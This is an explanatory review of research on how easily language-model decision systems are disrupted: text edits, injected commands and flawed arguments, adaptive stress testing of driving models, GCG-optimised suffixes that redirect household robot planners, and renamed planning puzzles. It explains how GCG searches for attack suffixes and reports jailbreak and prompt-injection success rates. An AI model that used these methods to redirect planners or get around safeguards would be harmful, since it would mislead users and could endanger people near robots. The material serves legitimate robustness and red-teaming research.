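The physical decisions have the lowest combined rates, but this doesn't show that they are sturdier, because Lan and colleagues used different methods on different tasks. They did not run Charmer and SememePSO on the arm and driving tasks because of the computation required, and Charmer was the strongest method everywhere they did run it. They used the sensor method only on the physical tasks. With the shared methods alone, the arm decisions are more fragile than the general-knowledge answers, and may or may not be more fragile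 than the film reviews. DeepWordBug, a character method that needs less computation than Charmer, changed 33.3% of arm decisions after the check, compared with 18.4% for film reviews and 11.8% for general knowledge.

Nearly all of the arm failures that survived the check come from yes-or-no questions. After the check, edits changed 68.2% of the yes-or-no answers and 2.9% of the scores, although the rates had been similar before it (88.6% and 79.4%). Either most edits changed what the right score was, or the checkers could not reproduce the scores.

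The weakness on yes-or-no arm questions also seems specific to Jev. The same edits changed at most 7.3% of the other five models' decisions on these questions, but 18–47% on yes-or-no questions about film reviews.

For driving, the text methods edited only the notes that came with the sensor data. Each method changed 1–3% of decisions before the check, no more than the 3.2% that changed in eight reruns of the original request. Typos and rewording in the notes had no detectable effect on driving, perhaps because the decisions depend little on the notes. When a model judges a film review, the review is all the evidence it has, so an edit can do much more damage.

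Almost all the driving failures came from the altered sensor readings, which changed 14.0% of decisions before the check and 8.6% after it. These edits are the hardest to validate, because a changed speed or distance can change the right manoeuvre. Lan and colleagues did not compare meanings for sensor edits as they did for other edits, so the result depends on two language models judging the traffic situation correctly.

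These results don't show whether physical decisions are more sensitive to wording than ordinary language tasks. Testing that would require running every method on every task with the same number of queries. Jev's errors on unedited inputs are arguably a bigger concern for now, as it got 35% of the arm questions and 22% of the driving questions wrong.

### Models that played no part in the search

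Lan and colleagues selected 141 text edits from 120 samples and tested them on 30 models to find out whether newer or different models share the problem. Of these models, 24 were not used to select the edits. The selection favoured edits that had caused failures in several of the original six models, so the set is deliberately difficult and gives little indication of how often failures occur in normal use.

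All 24 models lost accuracy. OpenAI's decision service fell from 91.4% to 77.9%, and a 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity fell from 94.3% to 75.9%. Jev, the original target, fell from 97.9% to 27.0%.

GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, the small model that withstood edits best but often followed injected commands, got only 70 of the 141 unedited cases right. The edits changed 8 of those 70 decisions, an attack success rate of 11.4%. They also corrected 4 of its wrong answers, so its accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 46.8%. A model that is wrong half the time may resist edits partly because its decisions depend less on the text.

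The gap between edits and injected commands is even wider for tool selection. When Jev chose a function for a user's request, edits to the wording changed 2 of 60 decisions, while injected commands changed 58.

### Bad arguments and confidence thresholds

Some edits argue for a wrong answer without ordering the model to give it, which puts them between a harmless rewording and an injected command. In one question from *JevAdvBench*, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and the model must decide what a direct answer has to provide. The correct option is the limit. When the input ended with an added argument that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, so the answer must be the balance, Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of about 0.96.

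Flawed arguments of this kind changed 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with 92.0% for direct commands. Synonyms changed 9.1%, paraphrases 8.0% and reordering the options 2.4%. A filter that looks for commands would miss these arguments because they contain no instructions. The results depend on the reviewers' judgment that the added text left the correct answer unchanged, which is less clear for a customer message that argues for the wrong answer than for a typo.

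The percentages are also hard to compare with Lan and colleagues' 36.6%. *JevAdvBench* excludes rejected edits from the calculation, while Lan and colleagues count them as failed attacks. Counting them as failures lowers the overall rate in *JevAdvBench* from 46.3% to 32.3%. Even then, *JevAdvBench* counts each method on each question separately, whereas Lan and colleagues count a sample as a success if any method succeeds.

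As a safeguard, programs often act only when the model is confident and send other cases to a person. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, 58.7% of Jev's answers to attacked requests still passed, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. A threshold of 0.99 reduces this to about 3%, but then a person has to handle 62% of the requests.

The threshold works far better against rewording than against flawed arguments. Multiplying the share of answers that passed it by the share of those that were wrong gives 0.7% wrong actions for synonyms, 7.3% for character edits and 27.2% for flawed arguments. Synonyms tend to lower Jev's confidence, which the program can detect, but a flawed argument often leads Jev to a wrong answer with high confidence.

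The consequences of a wrong answer depend on the program that receives it. Lan and colleagues examine only the decision itself, while *Nudge the Judge* (2026) follows each altered decision through the program's code to the action it triggers. Its 2,273 cases come from 228 open-source Jev applications, including ones for payments and access control.

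## Reordered and noisy observations given to a model that drives

Altered sensor readings, which caused most of Jev's driving errors, are also a main subject of the study by Chakraborty and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They put small language models in control of a simulated highway car, a moon lander and a robot crossing a crowd, then automatically searched for versions of the prompt that made the models' decisions erratic or dangerous.

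### Rewording the prompt and degrading the sensors

The highway prompt lists the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the model's own car and of the five nearest vehicles. In one example, the car is travelling at 24.78 metres per second, and the vehicle 9.7 metres ahead is travelling at 19.48. At those speeds the car would hit the vehicle in under two seconds, so the car must brake or change lanes.

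The generator can change the order of details in this prompt, the three worked examples and the requested driving style. It can also simulate faulty sensors by leaving out some of the four readings or adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every number.

Noise of this size rarely matters to a driver. In the example, it moved the car's position from 575.00 to 574.85 metres. The lane reading also gives the distance along the road, which noise changed to 574.53, so the prompt contained two values for one quantity. The gap ahead was 9.5 or 10.0 metres, depending on which reading the model used, and the car had to act either way. Removing only the position reading hides very little, because the lane reading still gives the distance.

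Chakraborty and colleagues first made some of these changes by hand. They tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Dolphin 3.0 and Qwen 3.0 with 8 billion each, and DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion. A conventional planning program drove the car while each model gave its decision at every time step for both the original prompt and the changed ones. The inconsistency rate is the share of decisions that differed between the original and changed prompts.

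The paper shows these rates only in charts. Llama and Dolphin changed their decisions more often than DeepSeek and Qwen. Shuffling the details had a drastic effect, with or without noise. Worked examples made Llama more consistent, while the request for speed made DeepSeek less consistent.

The shuffling result is the clearest sign of a fault, since the order of the observations should not matter. Even so, part of the inconsistency is due to chance, because the models' answers were generated partly at random.

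### From a frozen moment to a score

The search can make nine changes to the prompt. Two set the driving style, four each remove one sensor reading, one removes the worked examples, one adds noise and one shuffles the details. Style, examples, noise and order have two options each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to keep at least one of the four sensor readings, so one driving moment has 16 × 15 = 240 possible prompt settings.

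To explore them, Chakraborty and colleagues use adaptive stress testing, a method that engineers have applied to aircraft collision avoidance. A program changes the conditions in a simulator step by step and earns a reward when the system under test gets closer to failure. For the highway car, it works like this:

1. Freeze the simulator at one moment.
2. Apply one of the nine changes to the prompt settings.
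3. Generate N prompts with the new settings and collect N decisions from the model (here N = 5).
4. Score how undesirable the five decisions are.
5. Use the rise or fall in that score as the reward, and choose the next change.

One of the scores is normalised Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the decisions are spread over the possible actions. If C_a is the number of samples that chose action a, then with five actions

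H = −(1 / ln 5) Σ_a (C_a / N) ln(C_a / N).

Actions that no sample chose add nothing. Dividing by ln 5, the largest possible value of the sum, puts H between 0 and 1. Suppose three samples are "idle" and two are "accelerate". Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) / ln 5 = 0.673 / 1.609 ≈ 0.42.

Five identical decisions score 0, and five different ones score 1.

A second score, action diversity, multiplies the terms (1 − C_a / N) for all five actions and rescales the result to the same range. For the same example, it is about 0.73. The third score is the negative of the average reward the simulator would give for the sampled actions. Because the simulator rewards speed and penalises collisions, this score detects bad driving even when all five decisions agree. Unlike the two diversity scores, however, it needs a formula for good driving.

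Five samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. If a model idles with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1 in every setting, its true entropy is 0.20, but about 8% of batches of five will split three to two and score 0.42. The model would then appear twice as uncertain as it is in about 19 of 240 settings, even though no change to the prompt had any effect. The program stores the first five decisions for each setting and reuses them, so a misleading score lasts for the rest of the search.

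### How the tree search picks the next change

More than 12,000 sequences of changes lead to the 240 settings. (Chakraborty and colleagues give 17,320, but that count includes sequences that remove all four readings, which their rules forbid.) The search arranges these sequences as a tree. The root is the frozen moment before any change, each branch adds one change, and each node is a prompt setting. Monte-Carlo tree search then explores the tree in rounds of four steps:

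1. Start at the root and follow the most promising branches until reaching a node that still has untried changes.
2. Add a branch for one of those changes.
3. Continue with further changes, often random ones, down to a depth limit, and add up the rewards.
4. Go back up the path and update the average reward of every branch on it.

A promising branch is one that has paid well or one that the search has hardly tried. A common rule adds the two considerations together:

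average reward + c √(ln n / n_b),

where n is the number of visits to the node, n_b the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant. Take c = 0.2 and a node with 11 visits. A branch with 10 visits and an average reward of 0.30 gets 0.40. A branch with one visit and a reward of 0.20 gets 0.51, so the search tries that one next. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) applies the same method to finding good chains of reasoning. In the Illinois study a high reward marks a prompt that makes the model behave badly.

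Suppose the first change leaves all five decisions the same, the second splits them three to two, and the third splits them four to one. The entropies are 0, 0.42 and 0.31, so the rewards are 0, +0.42 and −0.11. They add up to 0.31, the entropy of the last setting, so the total includes no extra reward for passing through a setting with higher entropy.

This reward ignores how likely the conditions are, which adaptive stress testing usually takes into account. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the method as traditionally steering a system towards likely failures, with a reward that includes the probability of the conditions. In the driving study, the reward treats losing three sensors at once as no less plausible than losing one. Chakraborty and colleagues note that it could penalise unlikely sensor failures. Without such a penalty,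 the search shows which settings disrupt a model but not how often a real car would meet them.

### What the search found on the highway

For each model except DeepSeek, which was too slow, Chakraborty and colleagues chose 20 highway moments whose descriptions were least alike. For each moment they ran a full search of 1,000 rounds, which covers essentially all the settings, and two short searches of 100 and 64 rounds, which cover about 60 settings each. For searches that maximised action diversity, the table gives the share of visited settings in which five samples contained at least three different actions. Searches that maximised entropy gave similar figures.

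| Model | Full search | 100 rounds | 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.0 (8 billion) | 24% | 20% | 20% |

Llama gave three or more different answers in most settings, which is poor for a driver with five possible actions. Dolphin gave three or more different answers more than twice as often as Qwen, which is the same size, so size alone does not explain the differences.

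Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a short search characterises a model about as well as a full one. That seems right, but 60 settings picked at random would on average reproduce the full search's percentages too. If the search were concentrating on weak spots, the short runs should contain a larger share of uncertain settings than the whole space, and in this table they do not. The table is not a decisive test, however, because the share of settings with three or more actions is not exactly what the search maximises. A later version of the paper also compares the search directly with two random searches.

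A space of 240 settings may not need a clever search. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that trying every setting at 20 moments would take 24,000 model outputs and cost about $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices. The search would matter much more with finer changes, such as a separate choice of noise for every vehicle.

### The moon lander and the crowd

The lander simulator adds random gusts of wind, and the model chooses between firing one of three thrusters and switching all engines off. Chakraborty and colleagues used the negative-reward score for this test, with Qwen controlling the lander. In the scenario they present, removing the position reading consistently led to poor rewards. Without that reading, no pilot could tell how high the lander is or which way to steer to reach the goal at (0, 0).

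Qwen's reasoning could be faulty even when every reading was in place. In one sample answer, the lander was drifting slightly upward and Qwen fired the main engine to begin the descent, although, according to the prompt, this engine pushes the lander up.

In the crowd simulator, a robot has to cross an arena with 20 moving people, and its decision is a velocity in two dimensions. Two velocities are almost never exactly equal, so counting identical actions does not work. The score is the average distance between the sampled velocities:

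P = 2 / (N(N − 1)) Σ_{i<j} ‖a_i − a_j‖.

If three samples are (1, 0) and two are (0, 1), six of the ten pairs are √2 apart and P is about 0.85. Like entropy, P cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In one example with an unchanged prompt, Qwen answered with the velocity (−0.71, 0.75), whose speed of 1.03 exceeds the maximum of 1.00 that the prompt gave for the robot. Five copies of that answer would have a P of zero.

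### Predicting uncertainty at run time

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether the stored searches could be used during a drive to predict when the model would be uncertain. At each new moment, the program finds the most similar stored moment and the five settings under which the model was least uncertain there. If the decisions recorded under those settings have high entropy, the program predicts that the model will be uncertain now. To check these predictions, the researchers sampled new decisions at the current moment under the same five settings and labelled the moment uncertain if the model chose three or more different actions.

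The table shows the AUC, the chance that the program gives a randomly picked uncertain moment a higher warning score than a randomly picked certain one. Random guessing gives 50%. These figures come from the searches that maximised action diversity.

| Model | Moments labelled uncertain | AUC, full search | AUC, 100 rounds | AUC, 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 85–91% | 64% | 52% | 47% |
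| Dolphin 3.0 | 68–87% | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.0 | 33–38% | 70% | 65% | 87% |

For Llama and Dolphin, the short searches predict little better than guessing. The Qwen results are better, but oddly, the search that uses the least compute beats the full one by 17 points. Small samples are a likely reason. The percentages seem to be out of 33 moments for Llama, of which only three to five were certain, and out of 45 for Qwen, so a few moments going the other way would change these results.

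Sampling new decisions gave firmer evidence that the searches found real effects. The researchers took the highest-entropy and lowest-entropy settings from the closest stored moment and sampled new decisions with them, and the settings influenced how varied the decisions were. The difference was clearest for Qwen, the most consistent of the three models to begin with.

### Does a changed decision mean a worse one?

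Chakraborty and colleagues treat inconsistent decisions as a form of hallucination, which they define as outputs that are infeasible, undesirable or irrelevant. This is fair for shuffled details and mostly fair for noise this small. It is less fair for removed readings, because slowing down can be the right response to missing information. In the later version, they accept that some inconsistency is to be expected. They do not use a label check like the one Lan and colleagues used, so they do not separate justified changes from mistakes.

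In the study's driving test, which covered ten drives with Qwen, prompts chosen to make the model's decisions uncertain did not produce clearly different driving from prompts chosen to make them certain. Prompts chosen by the simulator's reward did have an effect. Those meant to be good for the next step raised the immediate reward by making the car go faster, which led to crashes. Entropy, the measure of the model's uncertainty, is probably best used as a cue to look more closely at a prompt setting.

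Counting changed decisions can overstate the number of bad ones, so a better test would vary scenes for which the right decision is known. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) does this for driving systems in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, using groups of similar scenes that include some where the system should stop. A score for the whole drive can hide bad decisions. BridgeDrive, for example, had the fourth-highest driving score (71.8) but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving system (0.26).

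### Do stronger models have the same problem?

All four models are small by current standards, and Qwen ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode because a single driving decision could have taken more than five minutes with it. The inconsistency rates are therefore weak evidence about current frontier models, but the method would work on those models too, since it needs only a model's outputs.

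More recent tests of other systems differ on how much disturbances matter. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information given to language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, while keeping the tasks solvable. Performance fell on both sets of tasks, and where the altered information entered mattered more than how it was corrupted. The models often passed the altered information on without noticing. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five then state-of-the-art models in a grid game with hidden information and noisy signals, and found large gaps between ordinary task-solving and robust performance.

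By contrast, a language model that controlled a robot arm in *Alpha* (2026) did as well as a scripted planner under physical and perceptual disturbances. Both succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes. *Alpha* concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under such disturbances. But the identical results may mean that the disturbances determined the outcome whichever planner was in control, in which case the test had little chance of revealing a difference in reasoning.

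## Optimised suffixes against household task planners

The search on the simulated highway had only 240 prompt settings to choose from. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size the early Llama models use, can take about 10⁹⁰ forms. In 2024, Liu and colleagues searched this space for suffixes that would make planners for household robots write the wrong plan. It was an early test of optimised strings on such planners, using three models from 2023. The study is still worth examining because later work uses its attack as a baseline, and because its high success rates depend on controls that it does not report.

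TaPA is a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained on 15,000 household instructions with step-by-step plans, as described in *Embodied Task Planning with Large Language Models*. Otter takes images as well as text. Llama-2-chat is a general-purpose chatbot.

### How the search works

The method is called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed it to make chatbots answer requests that they normally refuse. Let x be the user's request, s the suffix and y the output the attacker wants. GCG looks for the s that minimises the loss

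L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

where p is the probability that the model gives to y after reading x and s. If p is 1 in 1,000, the loss is 6.9. If p is 1 in 2, it is 0.7. For a planner, y would be text from the plan for some other task.

The search changes one token at a time. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, each step has 640,000 possible replacements, too many to try, so GCG uses gradients to make a shortlist. It represents the token at each position as a row of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if any one of these numbers rose slightly. For each position, Zou and colleagues keep the 256 tokens predicted to lower the loss most, which leaves 5,120 replacements.

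The estimates are unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is always a larger change. GCG therefore has to check them, as *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains. It picks 512 replacements at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It then computes new gradients and repeats the process, for up to 500 iterations in the original experiments. Testing the 512 candidates takes most of the computing time.

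The older AutoPrompt method works almost the same way as GCG, but it picks one position before testing replacements. With the same number of tests per iteration, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B produce an exact given string in 25% of cases, while GCG did so in 88%. GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter can catch many of them, as the later section on cleaning prompts describes. Researchers have also used the same search against models that control robots directly, which have their own section.

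### Starting from words related to the target

The standard search starts from a row of identical punctuation marks, but Liu and colleagues start from words related to the target task. If the attacker wants the robot to fetch a book, for example, the initial suffix mentions a book.

This should help because language models are more likely to name an object that their prompt already mentions, so the loss starts lower. GCG also replaces at most one token per iteration, so a search that starts with 20 useless tokens needs at least 20 iterations to replace them all, whereas one that starts with useful words can keep some of them.

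Saving iterations matters because the search is slow. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), which used GCG to make models produce one harmless word, reports an average of 12 hours on one graphics processor per string. The search sometimes needed a handwritten starting text to find a suffix easily. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), from the same month as the household study, also speeds up GCG with a better starting suffix and replaces several tokens at once.

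Related words do not always help, though. In attacks on a model defended against prompt injection, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that starting the optimisation from repetitions of the target phrase made no difference, but starting from a suffix that had worked on another example raised the success rate from 6% to 16%.

### The EIRAD dataset and the main results

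Liu and colleagues built a dataset called EIRAD (Embodied Intelligent Robot Attack Dataset), with 500 targeted and 500 untargeted cases in 100 simulated scenes. In a targeted case, the attacker wants the model to plan a specific task that the user did not request. Of these tasks, 450 are harmless and 50 are harmful. The results below are for the harmless ones. In an untargeted case, any plan unrelated to the user's request counts as a success.

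Liu and colleagues use BLIP-2, a model that handles both images and text, to measure how similar each step of the plan is to the target task, and they count a close enough match as a success. Jailbreak studies often count an attack as successful if the reply contains no words of refusal, but that test is useless here because a planner has no reason to refuse a harmless task. Requiring an exact match with a reference plan would not work either, since a plan can be worded in many ways.

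| Planner | Plain GCG | GCG starting from related words |
|---|---|---|
| TaPA | 32% | 72% |
| Otter | 81% | 95% |
| Llama-2-chat | 97% | 97% |

On Llama-2-chat, the related words cut the search from 142 iterations to 60 but did not make it more successful. On TaPA, the related words more than doubled the success rate. TaPA may be hardest to redirect because it was trained only to turn one request into one plan, while a chatbot learns to follow almost any instruction in its prompt.

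### Would a plain command have done as well?

Zou and colleagues point out that a short phrase telling the model to forget the request and do something else can override the original prompt. This doesn't help with a jailbreak, because the chatbot then does something harmless. But in EIRAD's harmless cases, the attacker wants the planner to do a different harmless task, and a plain request for that task would probably work without any optimisation.

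Liu and colleagues do not report a test with a plain request or with the related words alone, so their comparison shows that the new starting point improves GCG, but not that GCG is needed to redirect a planner. *Claudini* (2026), which compares more than 30 such methods, avoids this problem in some of its tests by asking for random sequences of tokens, so the search cannot exploit their meaning.

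*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a different team, makes the missing comparison on newer models. It uses three environments: ProgPrompt, which writes household plans as programs; VoxPoser, which moves a simulated robot arm; and AI2-THOR, a set of simulated rooms. Each attack had a goal fixed in advance. Judging by the percentages, each environment had 150 tasks. The attack rates cover only the tasks that the planner solved without an attack, between 38 and 105 of the 150. The suffix attack in this table follows the EIRAD study.

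| Model | Environment | Tasks solved without attack | Plans redirected by a plain command | Plans redirected by the suffix | Suffix goals carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 45% | 66% | 40% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 25% | 87% | 74% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 69% | 88% | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 37% | 51% | 60% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 39% | 81% | 76% | 33% |
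| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 70% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 30% | 29% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 41% | 68% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 69% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

In seven of the nine rows, the plain command redirected at least as many plans as the suffix, and in one of the other two the difference was a single task. The command is a prompt injection by the definitions in the first section, and a suffix that contains words from another task may work partly as a garbled prompt injection.

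Liu, Wang and colleagues do not explain how they built suffixes for a closed model like GPT-5.6-luna, whose gradients they could not compute. Suffixes optimised on the model itself might work better, so the comparison may understate how effective they can be.

On GPT-5.6-luna in AI2-THOR, five quite different attacks each appeared to redirect six or seven of 105 plans. The 7% rates therefore seem to be a baseline that probably has nothing to do with the attacks, perhaps because the normal plan already does what the attacker wants in a few tasks. EIRAD's targeted rates may include a similar baseline, but only a test on unattacked plans would show whether they do.

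### What the similarity test can get wrong

Sentence similarity scores mostly measure whether two sentences are about the same topic, and they often miss negation, according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025). In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only in the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and the score rose to 0.98 when one of them was changed to mean the opposite. These results come from models other than BLIP-2, but BLIP-2 may well have the same weakness.

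A robot's step of taking a cup out of a cupboard could therefore score close to a target of putting it in. A reply that there is no book in the room could be counted as a plan to fetch the book. The test may also favour the improved search over plain GCG, because when a suffix starts with words from the target task, a planner can produce a match merely by repeating odd words from its prompt.

Because the test checks every step, a long plan has many chances to match by accident. If each step had a 2% chance, an 11-step plan would match about 20% of the time. The real figure depends on how similar a step must be to count as a match, and Liu and colleagues do not state that threshold. This does not make it likely that a 97% rate is mostly error, but smaller differences between attacks are hard to trust without a sample of plans checked by people.

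### A perfect score after nine iterations

The untargeted attacks succeeded in 100%, 80% and 57% of cases on the three planners. The 100% rate took only nine iterations, in which GCG can replace at most nine tokens. Either that planner is extremely fragile, or the test's criterion for an unrelated plan is too loose.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often plans would fail the same test without an attack. The rate could be substantial, because a good plan may share few words with the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues print an example from TaPA's training data in which the request is for a sandwich. The plan has 11 steps involving a plate, a knife, bread, lettuce and a tomato, and none of them contains the word "sandwich".

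Planners of that period also wrote many bad plans without any attack. In the same paper, 30 hired researchers judged plans for 60 household instructions. The reported percentages work out to 38 successes for TaPA, including only 4 out of 14 in kitchens. LLaMA without the extra training averaged 6% across the four types of room. *LoTa-Bench* (2024) reports that GPT-3 solved 21% of the tasks in ALFRED, a standard household benchmark, and GPT-4 solved 40%. These figures do not give the missing baseline, because a failed plan can still be related to the request, but they show that we cannot assume it is near zero.

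The baseline matters even more when a search makes many tries, because each try can succeed by chance. Suppose the search stops at the first plan that the test classifies as unrelated, and each iteration has an independent 11% chance of producing one by accident. The search would then take about nine iterations on average, and almost every case would succeed well before a limit of 500.

The rates of 80% and 57% on the other two planners suggest that the test doesn't accept everything. If the accident rate were 11% in every case, those rates would also have been close to 100%. If accidents explain the perfect score, they must be much more common with that planner's writing style than with the others'.

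Extra text may also do some damage even if no search has optimised it. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding harmless text that matched each attack in length and style. Text matched to the suffix reduced the share of ProgPrompt tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved from 45% to 19%. In AI2-THOR, the harmless text made no difference to any of the three models. Without this control, a researcher running an untargeted test would attribute the whole ProgPrompt loss to the attack.

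### Plans that a robot could carry out

Liu and colleagues also report an execution success rate of 45% to 48%, which is the share of plans from untargeted attacks that could be executed. The other plans, roughly half, would leave the robot stuck instead of making it do something else. That is still a failure for the user, but usually a less dangerous one. Without the same figure for unattacked plans, it is unclear how many of these failures the suffix caused.

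The 2026 results show a similar gap for targeted attacks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in VoxPoser, the suffix got the attacker's goal into 74% of plans, but the simulated robot achieved it only 34% of the time. A plan can name the right object and still fail because the object is out of reach or a drawer is closed. Huang and colleagues also note that suffix attacks designed for chatbots often lead to plans that a robot cannot execute.

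According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), later suffix attacks also optimise for executability and include tests on real robots. The EIRAD study was done entirely in simulation, and another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), classifies it that way.

### Why AutoDAN scored zero

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran another jailbreak method, AutoDAN, which had a success rate of 0 after the full 500 iterations. AutoDAN probably failed because it solves a different problem. The planners themselves were not robust, since GCG redirected them in up to 97% of cases.

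*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is designed to make a chatbot answer the user's own request. It starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts, combines and alters them to produce new versions, and keeps those that make the model most likely to open its reply by agreeing. It stops when the reply contains no words of refusal. A planner given a harmless request agrees from the start, so AutoDAN has no refusal to overcome.

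Attacks in EIRAD must make the planner switch to another task, which AutoDAN's edits are unlikely to do. AutoDAN uses a language model to rewrite prompts while preserving their overall meaning, and a second procedure to replace words with near-synonyms. Even with the attacker's task as its new target, it would mostly produce variations on a jailbreak, and nothing in the method would lead these to mention the book the robot is supposed to fetch.

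### Attacks without access to the model

GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so it cannot attack a closed commercial model directly. An attacker can still optimise a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues did this with jailbreaks, counting a success if any of several suffixes worked. They succeeded on 87% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2% of those to Claude 2. The review *SoK* (2026) reports that an improved version of GCG still requires gradients and transfers poorly to stronger closed models.

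Three months before the household study, Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?*, tested whether suffixes optimised on one model also work on another, using city navigation systems. Their main target, VELMA, reads directions and descriptions of New York streets and chooses at each step whether to go forward, turn left or right, turn around or stop. A suffix optimised on the original LLaMA cut the share of routes completed by the best version of VELMA from 24.5% to 3.9%. That version runs on a fine-tuned LLaMA model, so the attacker needed only the weights of the original public model.

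The same suffix also reduced route completion from 10.0% to 3.8% when GPT-4 made the decisions. On LM-Nav, another navigation system, successes fell from 8 out of 10 to 1 out of 10 in a small environment and to 3 out of 10 in a larger one.

Wen and colleagues print the unattacked scores next to the attacked ones, which makes the drops in score much easier to interpret than EIRAD's untargeted rates. However, they report no results for a random suffix of the same length, so some of the drop may come from adding any irrelevant text. Their formula, as printed, minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct action, which would make that action more likely. They presumably meant to maximise it, since the suffixes lowered scores so much.

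## Renamed actions and objects in planning puzzles

The household suffix study used a sentence-similarity score to count successes, so some of them are open to doubt. Planning puzzles mostly avoid this problem because a program can check every plan. A short proof also shows that changing the names in a puzzle does not change its solution, so renamed puzzles give a fairly clean test of how much language models rely on the everyday meaning of words when they plan.

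### Why the names should not matter

Blocks World is an old puzzle from planning research. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. If blocks a and b are on the table and block c is on a, reaching the goal of having a on b takes four steps.

The table shows these steps under their usual names and under a set of unrelated words that researchers often use instead, as listed in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024). In this set, "craves" means "is on top of", "province" means "has nothing on top", "planet" means "is on the table", "pain" means "is in the hand", and "harmony" means "the hand is empty".

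| Step | Usual names | New names | What the step requires, in the new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack c from a | feast c a | c craves a, province c, harmony |
| 2 | put down c | succumb c | pain c |
| 3 | pick up a | attack a | province a, planet a, harmony |
| 4 | stack a on b | overcome a b | pain a, province b |

The renamed prompt defines every action in the new words, so it contains all the information needed to find the plan.

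The same argument works for any puzzle. Let f be a renaming that gives every symbol its own new name. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, del(a) for the facts it removes, add(a) for the facts it adds, and s′ for the state it produces from state s. Because f never merges two names,

pre(a) ⊆ s exactly when f(pre(a)) ⊆ f(s), and

f(s′) = (f(s) \ f(del(a))) ∪ f(add(a)).

An action is possible in the renamed puzzle exactly when it is possible in the original, and it leads to the renamed version of the same next state. Because this holds at every step, the renamed plan reaches the renamed goal if and only if the original plan reaches the original goal. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) proves this for renamed objects.

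The proof fails if two symbols share a new name. If "is in the hand" and "has nothing on top" were both renamed "province", the hand could stack block a on block b without holding a. An experiment therefore has to give each symbol a different name.

### The first renamed puzzles

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes two renamed versions of each puzzle, one with misleading words and one with random strings, to test whether language models work out plans from the rules in the prompt or rely on what they have read about picking things up and putting them down. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the idea of renaming goes back to the planning researcher Drew McDermott, whose Mystery domain disguised a problem about delivering cargo. The version of Blocks World with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld after his domain.

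Early models did badly on the renamed puzzles. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4, given one worked example in the prompt, solved 206 of 600 ordinary puzzles (34.3%) but only 26 of the renamed ones (4.3%). No ordinary language model in the study reached 5% on the renamed set. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every puzzle in both sets in about a quarter of a second each.

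With random strings instead of misleading words, o1-preview's score fell further, to 37.3%. This test also used a different prompt format, so the effect of the strings can't be separated from the effect of the format. On a second PlanBench puzzle, o1-preview solved 94% of problems with the usual names and 52% with new ones (*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, 2024).

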